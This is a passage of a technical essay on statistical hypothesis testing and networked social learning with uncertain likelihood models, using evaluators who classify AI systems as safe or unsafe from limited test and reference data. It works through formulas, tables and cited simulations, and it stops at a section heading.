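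$$\tilde P(n,t\mid r)=\int_0^1 q^{n}(1-q)^{t-n}f(q\mid r)\,dq=\frac{B(r+n+1,\;R-r+t-n+1)}{B(r+1,\;R-r+1)}$$

Under this formula, the probability that the next test is a fail is (r + n + 1)/(R + t + 2). The evaluator now pools the reference results with the new ones, which makes sense because both come from the same kind of system if the hypothesis is true.

Averaging in this way often gives better predictions than using a single estimate. *Adaptive Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions* (2026) cites a known result for normally distributed data with an unknown mean. Predictions that average over the mean with a uniform prior dominate those that use the maximum-likelihood estimate.

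### Comparing hypotheses with unequal reference data

The evaluator still has to turn these probabilities into beliefs, usually by normalising them (rescaling them to sum to one). *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Uncertain Models* (Hare, Uribe and colleagues, 2019) shows that normalising can favour a false hypothesis that has more reference data than the true one. In the paper's example, the player has rolled the true die 45 times and another die between 100 and 1,250 times. The false hypothesis ends up with the higher belief however often the player rolls the unlabelled die. Chance doesn't explain this, because both tallies match the dice's real probabilities perfectly. The range of roll counts for the other die that produces this error shrinks when the player has rolled the true die 65 times, and shrinks again at 85.

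The same thing can happen with AI systems if two categories are similar. Suppose the evaluator adds a "borderline" category, whose systems fail 25% of tests. It has 100 reference results for "borderline", with 25 fails, but only 20 for "unsafe", with 6 fails. If it then tests an unsafe system indefinitely, its normalised beliefs in these two hypotheses approach about 55% for "borderline" and 45% for "unsafe".

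The evaluator favors "borderline" because its larger sample makes its predictions more specific. The 100 results for "borderline" narrow the plausible failure rates to between about 17% and 34%, while the 20 results for "unsafe" leave a range of 12% to 51%. A failure rate of 30% lies in both ranges but is more probable under the narrower one. With 1,000 reference results, the range for "borderline" would be too narrow to include 30%, and the evaluator would strongly favor "unsafe".

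Hare and colleagues conclude that evaluators should not normalise across hypotheses when their reference data are unequal. The example alone is not a strong argument for this. If the list of hypotheses is complete and the uniform prior is reasonable, normalising is just Bayes' rule, and 55% fairly reflects that the evaluator can hardly tell the two categories apart.

The argument is stronger if the list of categories may be incomplete. Suppose the reference data are 3 failures in 10 tests for "unsafe" and 1 in 10 for "safe", and a new system fails 60% of its tests. Normalising gives a belief of 96% in "unsafe", but only because "safe" fits even worse. The evaluator would not learn that the system resembles neither category.

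### Dividing by a no-data model

Hare and colleagues instead compare each hypothesis with a model based on no reference data at all. An evaluator with this model starts from the uniform prior and learns only from the new system's results. The uncertain likelihood ratio is the probability of the new results given the reference data, divided by their probability under the no-data model:

$$\Lambda(t)=\frac{\tilde P(n,t\mid r)}{\tilde P(n,t\mid \text{no data})}=\frac{B(r+n+1,\;R-r+t-n+1)}{B(r+1,\,R-r+1)\;B(n+1,\,t-n+1)}$$

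For an evaluator working alone, this ratio is its belief in the hypothesis. This belief is a score that starts at 1, not a probability, and the scores for different hypotheses need not add up to any fixed total.

The evaluator can update the score one test at a time. If the new system has failed n of its first t tests, another fail multiplies the score by

$$\ell(\text{fail})=\frac{(r+n+1)/(R+t+2)}{(n+1)/(t+2)}$$

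The numerator is the probability of a fail estimated from the reference data and the new results together, and the denominator is that probability estimated from the new results alone. For a pass, the formula uses counts of passes instead of fails. For tests with K possible outcomes, K replaces the 2.

These updates can look odd at first, because a fail can lower the score for "unsafe". With 3 fails in 10 reference tests for "unsafe", a fail on the first new test lowers that score from 1 to 0.67, because the probability of a fail is initially one-half under the no-data model but only one-third under the reference data. A later fail can raise the score. If the new system has failed only one of its first ten tests, a fail on the next test multiplies the score for "unsafe" by about 1.36.

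As testing continues, the updates approach 1. After 1,000 tests with 300 fails, the numerator and denominator are both about 30.04%, so another result hardly changes the score. With an exact likelihood model, a fail triples the odds of "unsafe" over "safe" whether it comes in the first test or the thousandth.

### The limit after endless testing

The formula for Λ stays the same if the reference results and the new results swap places. An evaluator can therefore calculate the score the other way round, by using the new results to estimate the new system's failure rate and then finding how probable the reference data would be at that rate. After endless testing it knows the new system's true failure rate, p, exactly. The score approaches

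$$\Lambda\;\longrightarrow\;(R+1)\binom{R}{r}p^{r}(1-p)^{R-r}$$

This is R + 1 times the binomial probability of r fails in R tests of a system with failure rate p. The factor R + 1 comes from the no-data model, which gives every count from 0 to R the same probability, 1/(R + 1). The limit is therefore high if the reference data are typical of a system like the new one, and low otherwise.

With 3 fails in 10 reference tests, the binomial probability at a failure rate of 30% is 0.267, so the score for "unsafe" approaches 11 × 0.267, or about 2.9. If the new system fails 10% of the time, the probability is 0.057 and the score approaches 0.63. The table gives the score for "unsafe" after different numbers of tests, assuming the new system fails exactly its expected number.

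| Tests of the new system | 3 fails in 10 reference tests; new system fails 30% | 3 in 10; new system fails 10% | 30 in 100; new system fails 30% | 30 in 100; new system fails 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 0.78 | 6.2 | 0.013 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 0.65 | 8.4 | 0.00001 |
| Limit | 2.9 | 0.63 | 8.8 | 0.000002 |

With ten reference results, the evaluator gains almost nothing after the first hundred tests. Even unlimited testing separates the two kinds of system by a factor of less than five, compared with more than four million when there are 100 reference results. The table also shows the swap, since 100 tests against 10 reference results give the same 2.8 as 10 tests against 100. More testing of the new system cannot make up for missing reference data, because it gives the evaluator a more precise estimate of how that system behaves but no information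 about how unsafe systems behave.

The score for a false hypothesis can also rise before it falls. A system that fails 10% of the time scores 1.4 on "unsafe" after ten tests, and the score drops below 1 only later. In simulations for their 2020 paper, Hare and colleagues also found that the scores of some false hypotheses peaked and then declined. An evaluator that stops early may therefore count a false hypothesis as supported.

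Extra testing is more useful when each test has many possible outcomes. *Likelihood-free hypothesis testing* (2022) considers an experimenter who can simulate data from two distributions and wants to know which one produced some real data. The experimenter can tell even with too few simulations to estimate either distribution, but then needs more real data than someone with exact models would.

*Asymmetric Likelihood-Free Hypothesis Testing* (2026) extends the analysis to unequal reference data. Suppose there are 10,000 possible outcomes and two clearly different distributions, with 10,000 reference samples from one and 1,000 from the other. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, about 10 samples from the unknown source are enough to tell which distribution it follows. Discarding reference samples until both sets had 1,000 would raise that to about 100. An evaluator with many results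 from safe systems and few from unsafe ones should therefore use them all. The gain is much smaller in a pass/fail test, because the evaluator only has to learn one failure rate for each system.

### Accept, reject or not enough evidence

Hare and colleagues use the score for a test with three possible results. The evaluator chooses a threshold v greater than 1, and then judges each hypothesis separately:

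- If the score is at least v, it accepts the hypothesis as consistent with the new system.
- If the score is below 1/v, it rejects the hypothesis.
- If the score is in between, it does not have enough evidence to decide.

In the earlier example, where the unsafe reference system failed five tests out of ten, the evaluator's estimates gave odds of a trillion to 1 in favour of the wrong answer. With the same data, the uncertain likelihood ratios approach 1.1 for "unsafe" and 1.3 for "safe". Both are close to 1, so the evaluator would know that it could not decide.

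The evaluator can accept several hypotheses or none. Dividing by the no-data model does not change which hypothesis scores higher, because the divisor is the same for all of them. In the earlier example, "borderline" still scores higher than "unsafe", 5.0 to 4.0, but the evaluator would probably accept both. Even when the reference data are typical, at 3 in 10 for "unsafe" and 1 in 10 for "safe", an unsafe system ends with scores of 2.9 for "unsafe" and 1.3 for "safe", so endless testing would not rule out that it is safe.

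A low score for "unsafe" also doesn't mean that a system is safe. The system that fails 60% of its tests scores 0.47 on "unsafe" and 0.017 on "safe". It fails too often to resemble the known unsafe system, so an evaluator that released every system it couldn't match to a known unsafe one would release it.

The scores vary with the reference results that the evaluator happens to draw. Suppose that an evaluator draws ten fresh reference results from a system with a 30% failure rate, and then runs an unlimited number of tests on a new system. If the new system also fails 30% of the time, its score for "unsafe" wrongly ends below 1 when the reference system fails no tests or at least six, which happens in about 7.6% of draws. If the new system fails 10% of the time, its score for "unsafe" wrongly ends above 1 when the reference system fails two tests or fewer, which happens in about 38% of draws.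 With 100 reference results, these error rates fall to about 3.7% and 0.2%.

A stricter threshold does not solve the problem. With v = 3 and ten reference results, the evaluator can never accept "unsafe" for a system that fails 30% of the time, because the highest possible limit is 2.9. It wrongly rejects "unsafe" in about 4% of draws and is undecided in the rest. For a system that fails 10% of the time, it wrongly accepts "unsafe" in about 15% of draws, because fail counts vary less when failures are rarer, which lets the score go as high as 4.3. A sensible threshold depends on the new system's failure rate as well as on the amount of reference data. Hare and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to future work.

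### How much reference data is enough

High scores require much more reference data than low ones. If the reference data match the new system perfectly, the limit grows only with the square root of their number, approximately as

$$\Lambda\approx\sqrt{\frac{R}{2\pi p(1-p)}}$$

At a failure rate of 30%, a score of 10 requires about 130 reference results and a score of 100 about 13,000. If the reference data do not match the new system, the limit eventually falls exponentially with the number of reference results, at a rate equal to the KL divergence between the reference failure rate and the new system's. For a system that fails 10% of the time, about 25 typical reference results for "unsafe" lower the score to 0.1.

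When the two rates are close together, even rejection takes a lot of data. Hare and colleagues give an example with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and plot the limits for hypotheses from 10% to 90%. Even if the reference data are perfectly typical, the score for the false hypothesis of 50% stays above 1 until there are about 100 reference results. Rare failures take even more data. For the higher of Kaur's two pairs of failure rates, 1% for an unsafe system and 0.5% for a safe one, the safe system's score for "unsafe" drops below 1 only after about 2,750 typical reference results from the unsafe system.

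An evaluator without enough reference data could instead adopt a colleague's view of how unsafe systems behave. *Contagious Misinterpretations* (2026) studies a group whose members exchange likelihood models in this way, as opinions, and never check them against data. The uncertain likelihood ratio has the advantage of showing how little data there is, because a hypothesis with no reference results always scores 1.

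Too much reference data can also cause trouble, because a new system may not match the reference systems exactly, whereas the unlabelled die in the dice example is an exact copy of one of the labelled dice. As reference data grow without limit, the score goes to infinity if the new system's failure rate equals the reference rate and to zero if it differs at all. Suppose the reference systems fail 30% of tests and a new system fails 28%. With 10,000 typical reference results, the new system's score for "unsafe" approaches 0.005, so the evaluator would firmly reject that hypothesis for a system almost as dangerous as the reference systems.

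The classical log-linear rule would pick whichever hypothesis is closest, so it would still choose "unsafe" over "safe". Hare and colleagues suggest that choosing the closest match amounts to admitting the models are imprecise. Unsafe systems differ from each other, so a range of failure rates would be a better model of the category. An evaluator can learn little about how wide that range is from many results on one unsafe system. Ten results from each of ten unsafe systems may therefore be more useful than a hundred from one.

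### Measurements on a scale

Some tests produce a number instead of a pass or fail, such as a rating of how harmful a response is. *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Gaussian Uncertain Models* (Hare, Uribe and colleagues, 2019) adapts the method to observations that follow a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. The evaluator averages over all plausible pairs of mean and variance, and the three-way test is the same. As the number of tests grows, the score approaches the probability density of the reference data at the new system's true mean and variance, divided by their density under the no-data model.

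The difficulty is choosing the no-data model. Failure rates lie between 0 and 1, so the uniform prior is an obvious choice. A mean can be any number, and a prior that treats all means equally has no finite total, so it cannot be the divisor. Hare and colleagues therefore chose a prior centred on zero with a moderate spread. They found that vaguer priors made the scores of false hypotheses jump far above 1 after a single observation, and that evaluators then needed more reference data to reject those hypotheses.

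This sensitivity arises because a vaguer no-data model spreads its probability more thinly, so almost any reference data look good in comparison. If only the mean is unknown and its prior is already wide, making the prior ten times wider multiplies every score by about ten, whether the hypothesis is true or false.

Pass/fail scores also depend on the no-data model. Suppose an evaluator is sure in advance that no system fails more than half of its tests, and uses a uniform prior from 0 to 50%. With 3 fails in 10 reference tests, the limit for a system that fails 30% of the time drops from 2.9 to about 1.7, and the limit for one that fails 10% of the time drops from 0.63 to 0.36. The ratio between the two limits stays the same, but both move relative to 1. Evaluators who want to compare scores would first have to agree on the no-data model.

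Hare and colleagues simulated the Gaussian version using two hypotheses with the same mean but variances of 2 and 2.5. When each network member had at most 100 reference results per hypothesis, beliefs in both hypotheses were near 1 after a million rounds. With 1,000 to 10,000 results, the belief in the true hypothesis ended higher and the belief in the false one lower.

### The general version and the wrong family of distributions

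In 2020, Hare and colleagues extended the method to a broad class of distributions. The likelihood model has some parameters φ, such as a failure rate, or a mean and a variance. The evaluator starts with a prior over the parameters, f₀, and updates it on the reference data r. The limit after endless testing is then

$$\Lambda\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{f(\varphi^*\mid r)}{f_0(\varphi^*)}$$

where φ\* is the set of parameters that best fits the new system. The score therefore measures how much the reference data have raised or lowered the plausibility of the parameters that the new system turns out to have. In the pass/fail example, the uniform prior has a height of 1 everywhere, and 3 fails in 10 reference tests raise it to 2.9 at a failure rate of 30%. The theorem requires that the distributions are smooth, that a fixed number of summary statistics captures all the relevant information in the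 data, and that the best-fitting parameters are unique. In a network that uses the log-linear rule with doubly stochastic weights, every member's belief approaches the geometric mean of these individual limits.

The theorem still holds if the evaluator chooses the wrong family of distributions, such as a normal distribution for data with several peaks. In that case, φ\* is the member of the family with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution. The scores still converge, but they may no longer separate hypotheses that really are different.

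Hare and colleagues show this in a simulation in which each hypothesis is a mixture of four normal distributions in two dimensions, but the evaluators assume a single normal distribution. Two of the three mixtures have the same overall mean and covariance. Their best-fitting normal distributions are therefore identical, and the evaluators cannot tell these two hypotheses apart, however much reference data or testing they have.

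Pass/fail tests can have the same problem. Two systems could each fail 30% of the tests in different ways. One might fail about 30% of the requests on every topic, while the other fails all the hacking requests, which make up 30% of the tests, and passes the rest. An evaluator that records only the total number of failures couldn't tell them apart.

A partial solution is to record results in more detail. In the simulation, Hare and colleagues divide the plane into a grid and count the observations in each cell. The problem is then about dice again, with one face per cell, and requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. A grid of 4 cells was too coarse to identify the true hypothesis. Finer grids separated the two mixtures that the normal model had confused.

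The third mixture was harder to rule out. With 16 cells and finite reference data, its score stayed near or above 1. With 64 cells, the evaluators could reject it if they had more than 1,000 reference results, but with 256 cells they needed even more, because each cell contained fewer observations. An evaluator that sorts its results by topic faces the same trade-off. With ten reference results spread evenly over ten topics, it has only one per topic, and its scores will provide little evidence about any of them.

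## Twenty evaluators with few reference results each

Suppose a new system is safe and fails 10% of its tests. An evaluator with ten reference results for "unsafe" has about a 38% chance of ending with a score above 1 for that hypothesis. Twenty such evaluators have 200 reference results between them, and a single evaluator with all 200 would almost never make this mistake. Whether the group can do as well depends on what its members exchange, and under the log-linear rule they exchange only their scores.

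### The group's limit

The group uses the classical log-linear rule with two changes. The update ℓ comes from the uncertain likelihood ratio, and nobody rescales the scores to sum to one:

$$\mu^i_{t+1}(\theta)=\ell^i_\theta(s^i_{t+1})\prod_j \mu^j_t(\theta)^{a_{ij}}$$

The main theorem of the paper that Hare and colleagues published in *IEEE Transactions on Signal Processing* in 2020 gives the value on which the group settles. It has these conditions:

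- Every link runs both ways, and a chain of links joins every pair of evaluators.
- The trust weights are doubly stochastic, and do not make beliefs cycle forever.
- Every evaluator starts with a score of 1 for every hypothesis and no results from the new system.
- Everyone reports its scores truthfully.

If the reference data are finite, every evaluator's score then converges, with probability one, to the geometric mean of the limits that the m evaluators would have reached alone:

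$$\mu^i_t(\theta)\;\longrightarrow\;\Big(\prod_{j=1}^{m}\tilde\Lambda^j_\theta\Big)^{1/m}$$

For example, three evaluators might each have ten reference results for "unsafe", with 3, 5 and 1 fails respectively. If the new system fails 30% of its tests, their separate limits are 2.9, 1.1 and 1.3, and all three end at about 1.6. The evaluators can have different amounts of reference data and run different tests.

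### Why disagreement dies out

As in the classical proof, an evaluator's log-score is a sum of the logarithms of everyone's past updates. Doubly stochastic weights eventually spread each logarithm evenly over the group.

In the classical case, each new result carries as much evidence as the first. A few recent results have always not yet spread, so the gaps between evaluators stay bounded but never disappear. With finite reference data, the updates approach 1, so their logarithms approach zero. Old results have had time to spread evenly and recent ones hardly matter, so the gaps shrink to zero. Each evaluator's log-score therefore approaches the plain average of the group's separate log-scores, each of which has a known limit.

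This argument doesn't require the evaluators' results to be independent. Independence matters only for deciding how much evidence the consensus represents. The later generalisation by Hare and colleagues, which covers measurements on a scale, reaches the same geometric mean but with a slightly weaker kind of convergence, in which the probability of any given error shrinks to zero.

### The simulation

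Hare and colleagues tested the theorem on 20 simulated agents. They placed the agents at random and linked those close together, forming a random geometric graph. Each observation had two possible outcomes. The first had a probability of 60% under the true hypothesis, and 55%, 50% and 40% under three false ones. Each agent drew a random number of reference results for each hypothesis, between 0 and 100 in one scenario and between 1,000 and 10,000 in another. In a third, the agents knew the probabilities exactly. Hare and colleagues ran each scenario 50 times, with fresh reference data and observations each time.

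The table shows the largest errors for any agent in any run with 0 to 100 reference results. Disagreement is how far an agent's score is from the group's average, as a percentage of that average. The other error is how far the score is from the theorem's limit, as a percentage of that limit.

| Hypothesis | Disagreement after 1,000 rounds | After 1,000,000 | Distance from limit after 1,000 rounds | After 1,000,000 |
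|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (true) | 7% | 0.006% | 14% | 0.4% |
| 55% | 9% | 0.012% | 27% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 13% | 0.011% | 40% | 0.9% |
| 40% | 24% | 0.016% | 100% | 1.7% |

The agents agreed with each other well before they reached the right value. Even when their scores were within a few per cent of each other, an observer could not conclude that the scores had stopped changing.

These errors measure how closely the agents followed the theorem, and a group can follow it perfectly while accepting a false hypothesis. In this set-up, when agents have 0 to 100 reference results each, the theorem gives a typical consensus of about 3.2 for the true hypothesis and about 2.4, 1.1 and 0.05 for the false ones, so the group would reject only the 40% hypothesis. With 1,000 to 10,000 results each, the typical consensus is about 34 for the true hypothesis and below one in a billion for even the closest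 false one. The number of agents and the network were the same in both scenarios, so it was the additional reference data that let the group identify the true hypothesis.

### Arithmetic averaging

Hare and colleagues also tried a DeGroot-type rule, which uses an arithmetic mean instead of a geometric one. An arithmetic mean is never smaller than the geometric mean of the same numbers, so the limit under this rule is at least as high as under the log-linear rule. They have no formula for this limit because it depends on the order in which the results arrive.

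Even with two evaluators and four test results, the order in which the evaluators see the results can change their average score. Suppose both have 3 fails in 10 reference tests for "unsafe", they give each other equal weight, and each sees one fail and one pass. If both see the fail first, their average score after two rounds is 1.23. If one sees the fail first and the other sees the pass first, it is 1.38. Under the log-linear rule, the geometric mean of their scores is 1.23 in both cases.

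In the simulation, the difference was much larger. With 0 to 100 reference results, the DeGroot-type score for the true hypothesis ended as high as 6.6 times the log-linear limit. With 1,000 to 10,000 results, the score for the false 55% hypothesis reached about 10,000 in the worst run, while the log-linear score was practically zero. The score for the 50% hypothesis reached about 690. All 20 agents agreed on these scores to within 1%.

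More reference data made the worst errors larger because arithmetic averaging rejects false hypotheses slowly. When the agents knew the probabilities exactly, their scores for these two false hypotheses were still in the thousands after 1,000 rounds in the worst runs, but had fallen to nearly zero after a million. Agents with exact models keep gaining evidence, so even a slow rule eventually rejects false hypotheses. With finite reference data, the updates approach 1, and a group that has not rejected a false hypothesis by then never will. Hare and colleagues conclude that a threshold for accepting hypotheses is harder to choose under the DeGroot-type rule, and they leave that choice to later work.

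### How much evidence a consensus represents

The log-linear limit is predictable, but the geometric mean does not reflect how much evidence the group has. Suppose five evaluators each have 3 fails in 10 reference tests and the new system fails 30% of the time. Each would reach a ratio of about 2.9 alone, so their consensus is also 2.9. If their reference data and tests are independent, an office that held all their results would multiply the five ratios and get about 218. With twenty evaluators, the consensus would still be 2.9, while the product would be more than two billion.

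Hare and colleagues treat the product as the benchmark for the group and note that each consensus value corresponds to exactly one product. But they apply the same three-way test to the consensus as to a lone evaluator's score, and a threshold that suits one evaluator is far too strict for twenty. If a group should accept a hypothesis when the product reaches 10, a group of five should accept at a consensus of 10^(1/5), or about 1.58, and a group of twenty at about 1.12. For rejection at a product of 0.1, the thresholds are about 0.63 and 0.89.

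An evaluator that knows the group's size m can also recover the product by raising the consensus to the power m. If nobody knows m, the group can find it by starting one evaluator at 1 and the rest at 0, then repeatedly taking arithmetic averages with doubly stochastic weights until everyone approaches 1/m. However, raising the consensus to the power m magnifies errors. In a group of twenty, a consensus that is 14% too high, the largest error for the true hypothesis after 1,000 rounds, makes the product about 14 times its correct value. An error of 0.4% makes it only 8% too high.

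Ignoring the size of the group can waste the best evidence in it. Suppose one evaluator has 100 typical reference results for "unsafe" and nineteen colleagues have none, so their own results leave every score at 1. The first evaluator alone would reach a score of 8.8 for a system that fails 30% of its tests and about 0.000002 for one that fails 10%. The group's consensus is 1.1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so with a threshold of 3 the group would be undecided in both cases.

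An evaluator whose tests cannot separate two hypotheses causes a different problem. With exact models, it is neutral between them. With finite reference data, it gives both a score above 1 because both match its results. Suppose three evaluators see a 30% failure rate under both the true hypothesis and a false one, while a fourth sees 20% under the true hypothesis and 30% under the false one. If each has 100 typical reference results per hypothesis, the fourth would give the false hypothesis a score of 0.52, but each of the other three would give it 8.8, for a consensus of 4.3. The true hypothesis would score about 9.1, but the group would probably accept both.

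In a simulation with this structure in the general paper by Hare and colleagues, only one of the four agents could tell the second hypothesis from the truth, and the two distributions were similar. With 1,000 to 10,000 reference results, the group's belief in that hypothesis still ended above 1. A group of specialists in different dangers would therefore need to compare the hypotheses' scores with each other as well as check each against a threshold.

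A single evaluator with plenty of reference data can also overrule the rest, because a mismatch lowers a score much faster than a match raises it. In the earlier example of a system that fails 28% of its tests, an evaluator with 10,000 reference results gave "unsafe" a score of 0.005. If four colleagues, each with 3 fails in 10 reference tests, give it 2.9, the consensus is 0.81, even though all five have equal trust weights. Hare and colleagues conclude more generally from this asymmetry that no number of agreeing members can establish that a hypothesis is true, since one more member with an exact model and contrary observations could still refute it.

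### Can more evaluators replace reference data?

Hare and colleagues do not calculate what happens as evaluators with little reference data join a group, but the answer follows from their theorem. Suppose each evaluator has its own R reference results from systems with a failure rate of q, and the new system's failure rate is p. As the group grows, the average of the evaluators' log-limits approaches its expected value over all the reference results they might have drawn:

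$$\ln\mu\;\longrightarrow\;\sum_{r=0}^{R}\binom Rr q^r(1-q)^{R-r}\,\ln\!\left[(R+1)\binom Rr p^r(1-p)^{R-r}\right]$$

This equals its value at a perfect match (p = q) minus R times the KL divergence between q and p. The number of evaluators does not appear in the formula. The table gives the results for "unsafe" when q is 30% and R is 10. The middle columns show the chance that the score ends above 1 after endless testing. The figures for twenty evaluators are approximate.

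| New system's failure rate | One evaluator | Twenty evaluators | Consensus in a very large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 92% | over 99% | 1.86 |
| 20% | 65% | 90% | 1.40 |
| 10% | 38% | 2% | 0.40 |

The large-group consensus for a matching system is 1.86 rather than 2.9 because most evaluators don't draw exactly three fails. Extra evaluators protect against unlucky draws, reducing the chance that the 10% system scores above 1 from 38% to about 2%.

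For a system that fails 20% of its tests, more evaluators make the wrong answer more likely. Ten reference results from a system with a 30% failure rate usually look compatible with a 20% rate too, and averaging many such judgments only confirms this. A very large group would give "unsafe" a score above 1 for any system with a failure rate between about 16% and 47%. Raising the consensus to the power m makes the error worse, since 1.40 to the power 20 is about 850. Each evaluator would need about 47 reference results of its own for the consensus on a 20% system to fall below 1.

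The group needs to combine its reference data before scoring. If all twenty evaluators run the same tests, they can add up their counts, which would typically give 60 fails in 200. The score for "unsafe" then approaches about 12 for a system that fails 30% of the time and 0.04 for one that fails 20%. The evaluators cannot get this result from their scores alone. Multiplying their separate ratios treats each evaluator's failure rate as a separate unknown, which is correct when they run different tests but wastes information when they run the same ones.

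If all the evaluators start from the same ten reference results, perhaps because only one known unsafe system is available, they all have the same limit, and the consensus equals it. Adding evaluators therefore does not change the consensus, and the chance of wrongly scoring "unsafe" above 1 for the 10% system stays at 38% however large the group is. Oukaci and colleagues remark that communication can reorganise information but cannot create it, which they say of groups with exact models but which also holds here.

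Multiplying the ratios would now be a serious mistake. Suppose the shared unsafe system happened to fail only one of its ten tests, and the new system fails 10%. Each evaluator's limit for "unsafe" and the consensus are then both 4.3. A group of twenty that treated its reference data as independent would raise this to the power 20 and get about 4 trillion. So the geometric mean is a reasonable default for evaluators that do not know how much their reference data overlap. If they know their data come from four separate sources, with five evaluators using each, they can raise the consensus to the power 4.

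Evaluators might instead share finished likelihood models without the counts behind them. *Contagious Misinterpretations* illustrates the danger with two communities that judge a vaccine by the share of severe cases among vaccinated people. One sees 70% and the other 30%. They also differ on what to expect from an effective vaccine, and the more influential community demands near-perfect protection. The two would conclude that the vaccine works if they shared only their beliefs, but they both conclude that it doesn't when the demanding standard spreads as well.

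### One-way and changing links

The theorem requires two-way links, but a government institute may read a contractor's reports without sending anything back. Doubly stochastic weights are difficult to arrange in a network with one-way links, because no evaluator controls how much its readers trust it. Uribe and colleagues solve this by having each evaluator keep a second number, y, which starts at 1.

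In each round, an evaluator j that sends its belief to d others divides its y into d + 1 equal shares, one for each recipient and one for itself. It does the same with its log-score multiplied by y. Each recipient adds up the shares, adds the logarithm of its own new update, and divides by its new y:

$$y^i_{t+1}=\sum_j\frac{y^j_t}{d_j+1},\qquad \ln\mu^i_{t+1}=\frac{1}{y^i_{t+1}}\Big(\ln\ell^i_{t+1}+\sum_j\frac{y^j_t\ln\mu^j_t}{d_j+1}\Big)$$

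The sums run over the evaluators that i receives from in that round, including itself. Suppose A sends to B and C, B sends to C, and C sends to A. The values of y settle at 1 for A, 0.67 for B and 1.33 for C, which receives from both of the others. Because the shares add up to what the sender had, the group neither loses nor duplicates evidence. Dividing by y corrects for C receiving more than B.

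Uribe and colleagues prove that every evaluator's log-score converges to the plain average of the group's separate log-limits, so all evaluators have equal weight whatever the shape of the network. As with exact models, the links can change from round to round if they recur often enough to connect everyone within some fixed number of rounds. A developer that never reads anyone else's conclusions still breaks this condition. Each sender must also know how many evaluators receive its belief, which is easy in a closed group but not for a laboratory that publishes its findings on a website.

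The theorem does not specify how long convergence takes, and Uribe and colleagues leave that question open. For a group of twenty, one constant in their proof is guaranteed only to be at least 1/20^20, even if the links connect everyone in every round.

They tested the rule with two hypotheses and 10, 20 or 30 agents on a directed network through which information spreads especially slowly. With 0 to 100 reference results, the typical consensus on the true hypothesis was 2.6 for 10 agents, 2.8 for 20 and 2.9 for 30. With 1,000 to 10,000 results, it was 35, 31 and 32. Tripling the number of agents had little effect on the consensus, while increasing the reference data about a hundredfold raised it more than tenfold. Larger groups also took longer to converge.

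### Fewer messages

In all these models, evaluators exchange scores after every test, or at least at regular intervals. Laboratories exchange them much less often, including Anthropic and OpenAI, which tested each other's models in 2025. Engineers have studied how much communication a network can do without, mainly to save bandwidth.

With exact likelihood models, a group can learn with much less communication. In *Social Learning under Randomized Collaborations*, İnan, Kayaalp and Telatar (2022) had members interact at random instead of with all their neighbours every time, and found that the group learns at the same long-run rate. In *Distributed Inference with Sparse and Quantized Communication* (2020), a member sends its belief in a hypothesis only when a set condition holds, and everyone still learns the truth. In one example with a chain of three members, all messages in one direction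 eventually stop.

*Communication Constrained Learning With Uncertain Models* (Hare, Uribe and colleagues, 2020) proposes that an agent with uncertain models send its belief in a hypothesis only if it has incorporated new information since its last message. This greatly reduces the number of messages, and the beliefs end up close to those of a network with full communication. The method suits evaluators with little reference data, whose scores hardly change after the first hundred or so tests.

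"Close to" is a weaker guarantee than the ones for exact models, probably because the limit is finite. A fixed error in an evaluator's log-odds eventually becomes negligible if evidence accumulates forever, but a 10% error remains when the score settles at 1.86. If an evaluator then raises the consensus to the power 20 to recover the group's total evidence, the 10% error becomes a factor of almost 7.

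Evaluators that meet only once can avoid the problem. They can multiply their scores if their tests and reference data are independent. If they also share their reference counts, they can check whether the data overlap, and those that ran the same tests can add their counts before scoring.

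## Evaluators who train classifiers instead of estimating likelihoods

To use the uncertain likelihood ratio, an evaluator must choose a family of distributions for its results. This is easy for passes and fails, but no standard family describes the long transcripts that evaluators also collect of a system at work. An evaluator can instead train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to tell two categories apart. *Network Classifiers Based on Social Learning* (Bordignon, Vlaski and colleagues, 2020) proposed putting the outputs of such classifiers into the log-linear rule, and called the method social machine learning.

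Each evaluator first trains its classifier alone, for example on 100 transcripts from known unsafe systems and 100 from known safe ones. For any new transcript, the classifier gives a probability that it came from an unsafe system, and the evaluator converts this probability to log-odds.

With equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, these log-odds are an estimate of the log-likelihood ratio. For example, if some kind of transcript is three times as common among the unsafe examples as among the safe ones, the odds that such a transcript is unsafe are 3 to 1, which is also the likelihood ratio. The evaluators can therefore exchange beliefs under the log-linear rule as if they had likelihood models. They may use different kinds of data and different classifiers, and they don't have to share either.

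### Why each evaluator subtracts its average output

A trained classifier is only an approximation, and its outputs may be biased in one direction. Suppose its log-odds average 1.5 for transcripts from unsafe systems and 0.5 for transcripts from safe ones. The classifier separates the two categories, but the log-linear rule adds up its outputs over many rounds. A lone evaluator testing a safe system would add an average of 0.5 per test to the log-odds that the system is unsafe. After ten tests, the odds would be about 150 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer.

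To correct this, the evaluator averages the classifier's output f over its N training examples and subtracts that average from every later output:

$$c(h)=f(h)-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}f(\tilde h_n)$$

Here h is a new transcript and the h̃'s are the training transcripts. Half the examples are safe and half are unsafe, so the training average is about 1.0, midway between the two class means. After the subtraction, the outputs average 0.5 for unsafe systems and −0.5 for safe ones. It no longer matters whether the original outputs were too high or too low overall, as long as they were higher for unsafe systems.

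Subtracting the training average slightly distorts the output of a perfect classifier. With failure rates of 30% and 10%, the exact log-likelihood ratio averages 0.154 for an unsafe system and −0.116 for a safe one. The training average is 0.019, so the corrected means are 0.135 and −0.135. Both means keep the correct sign, but the resulting beliefs are no longer exact probabilities.

Unequal numbers of examples cause more trouble, and an evaluator may well know many more safe systems than unsafe ones. If nine-tenths of its examples are safe, the training average lies close to the mean for safe systems. In the pass/fail example, even a perfect classifier would then add 0.243 per test for an unsafe system but only −0.027 for a safe one, and a small error in the average could make the evaluator judge safe systems unsafe. *Doubly Adaptive Social Learning* (Carpentiero, Bordignon and colleagues,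 2025) instead subtracts the log-odds of the two labels in the training data, which restores 0.154 and −0.116. This corrects for unequal numbers but not for a classifier that favors one label for other reasons. An evaluator could correct for both by averaging the outputs for safe and unsafe examples separately and subtracting the midpoint of the two averages.

### When the group learns the truth

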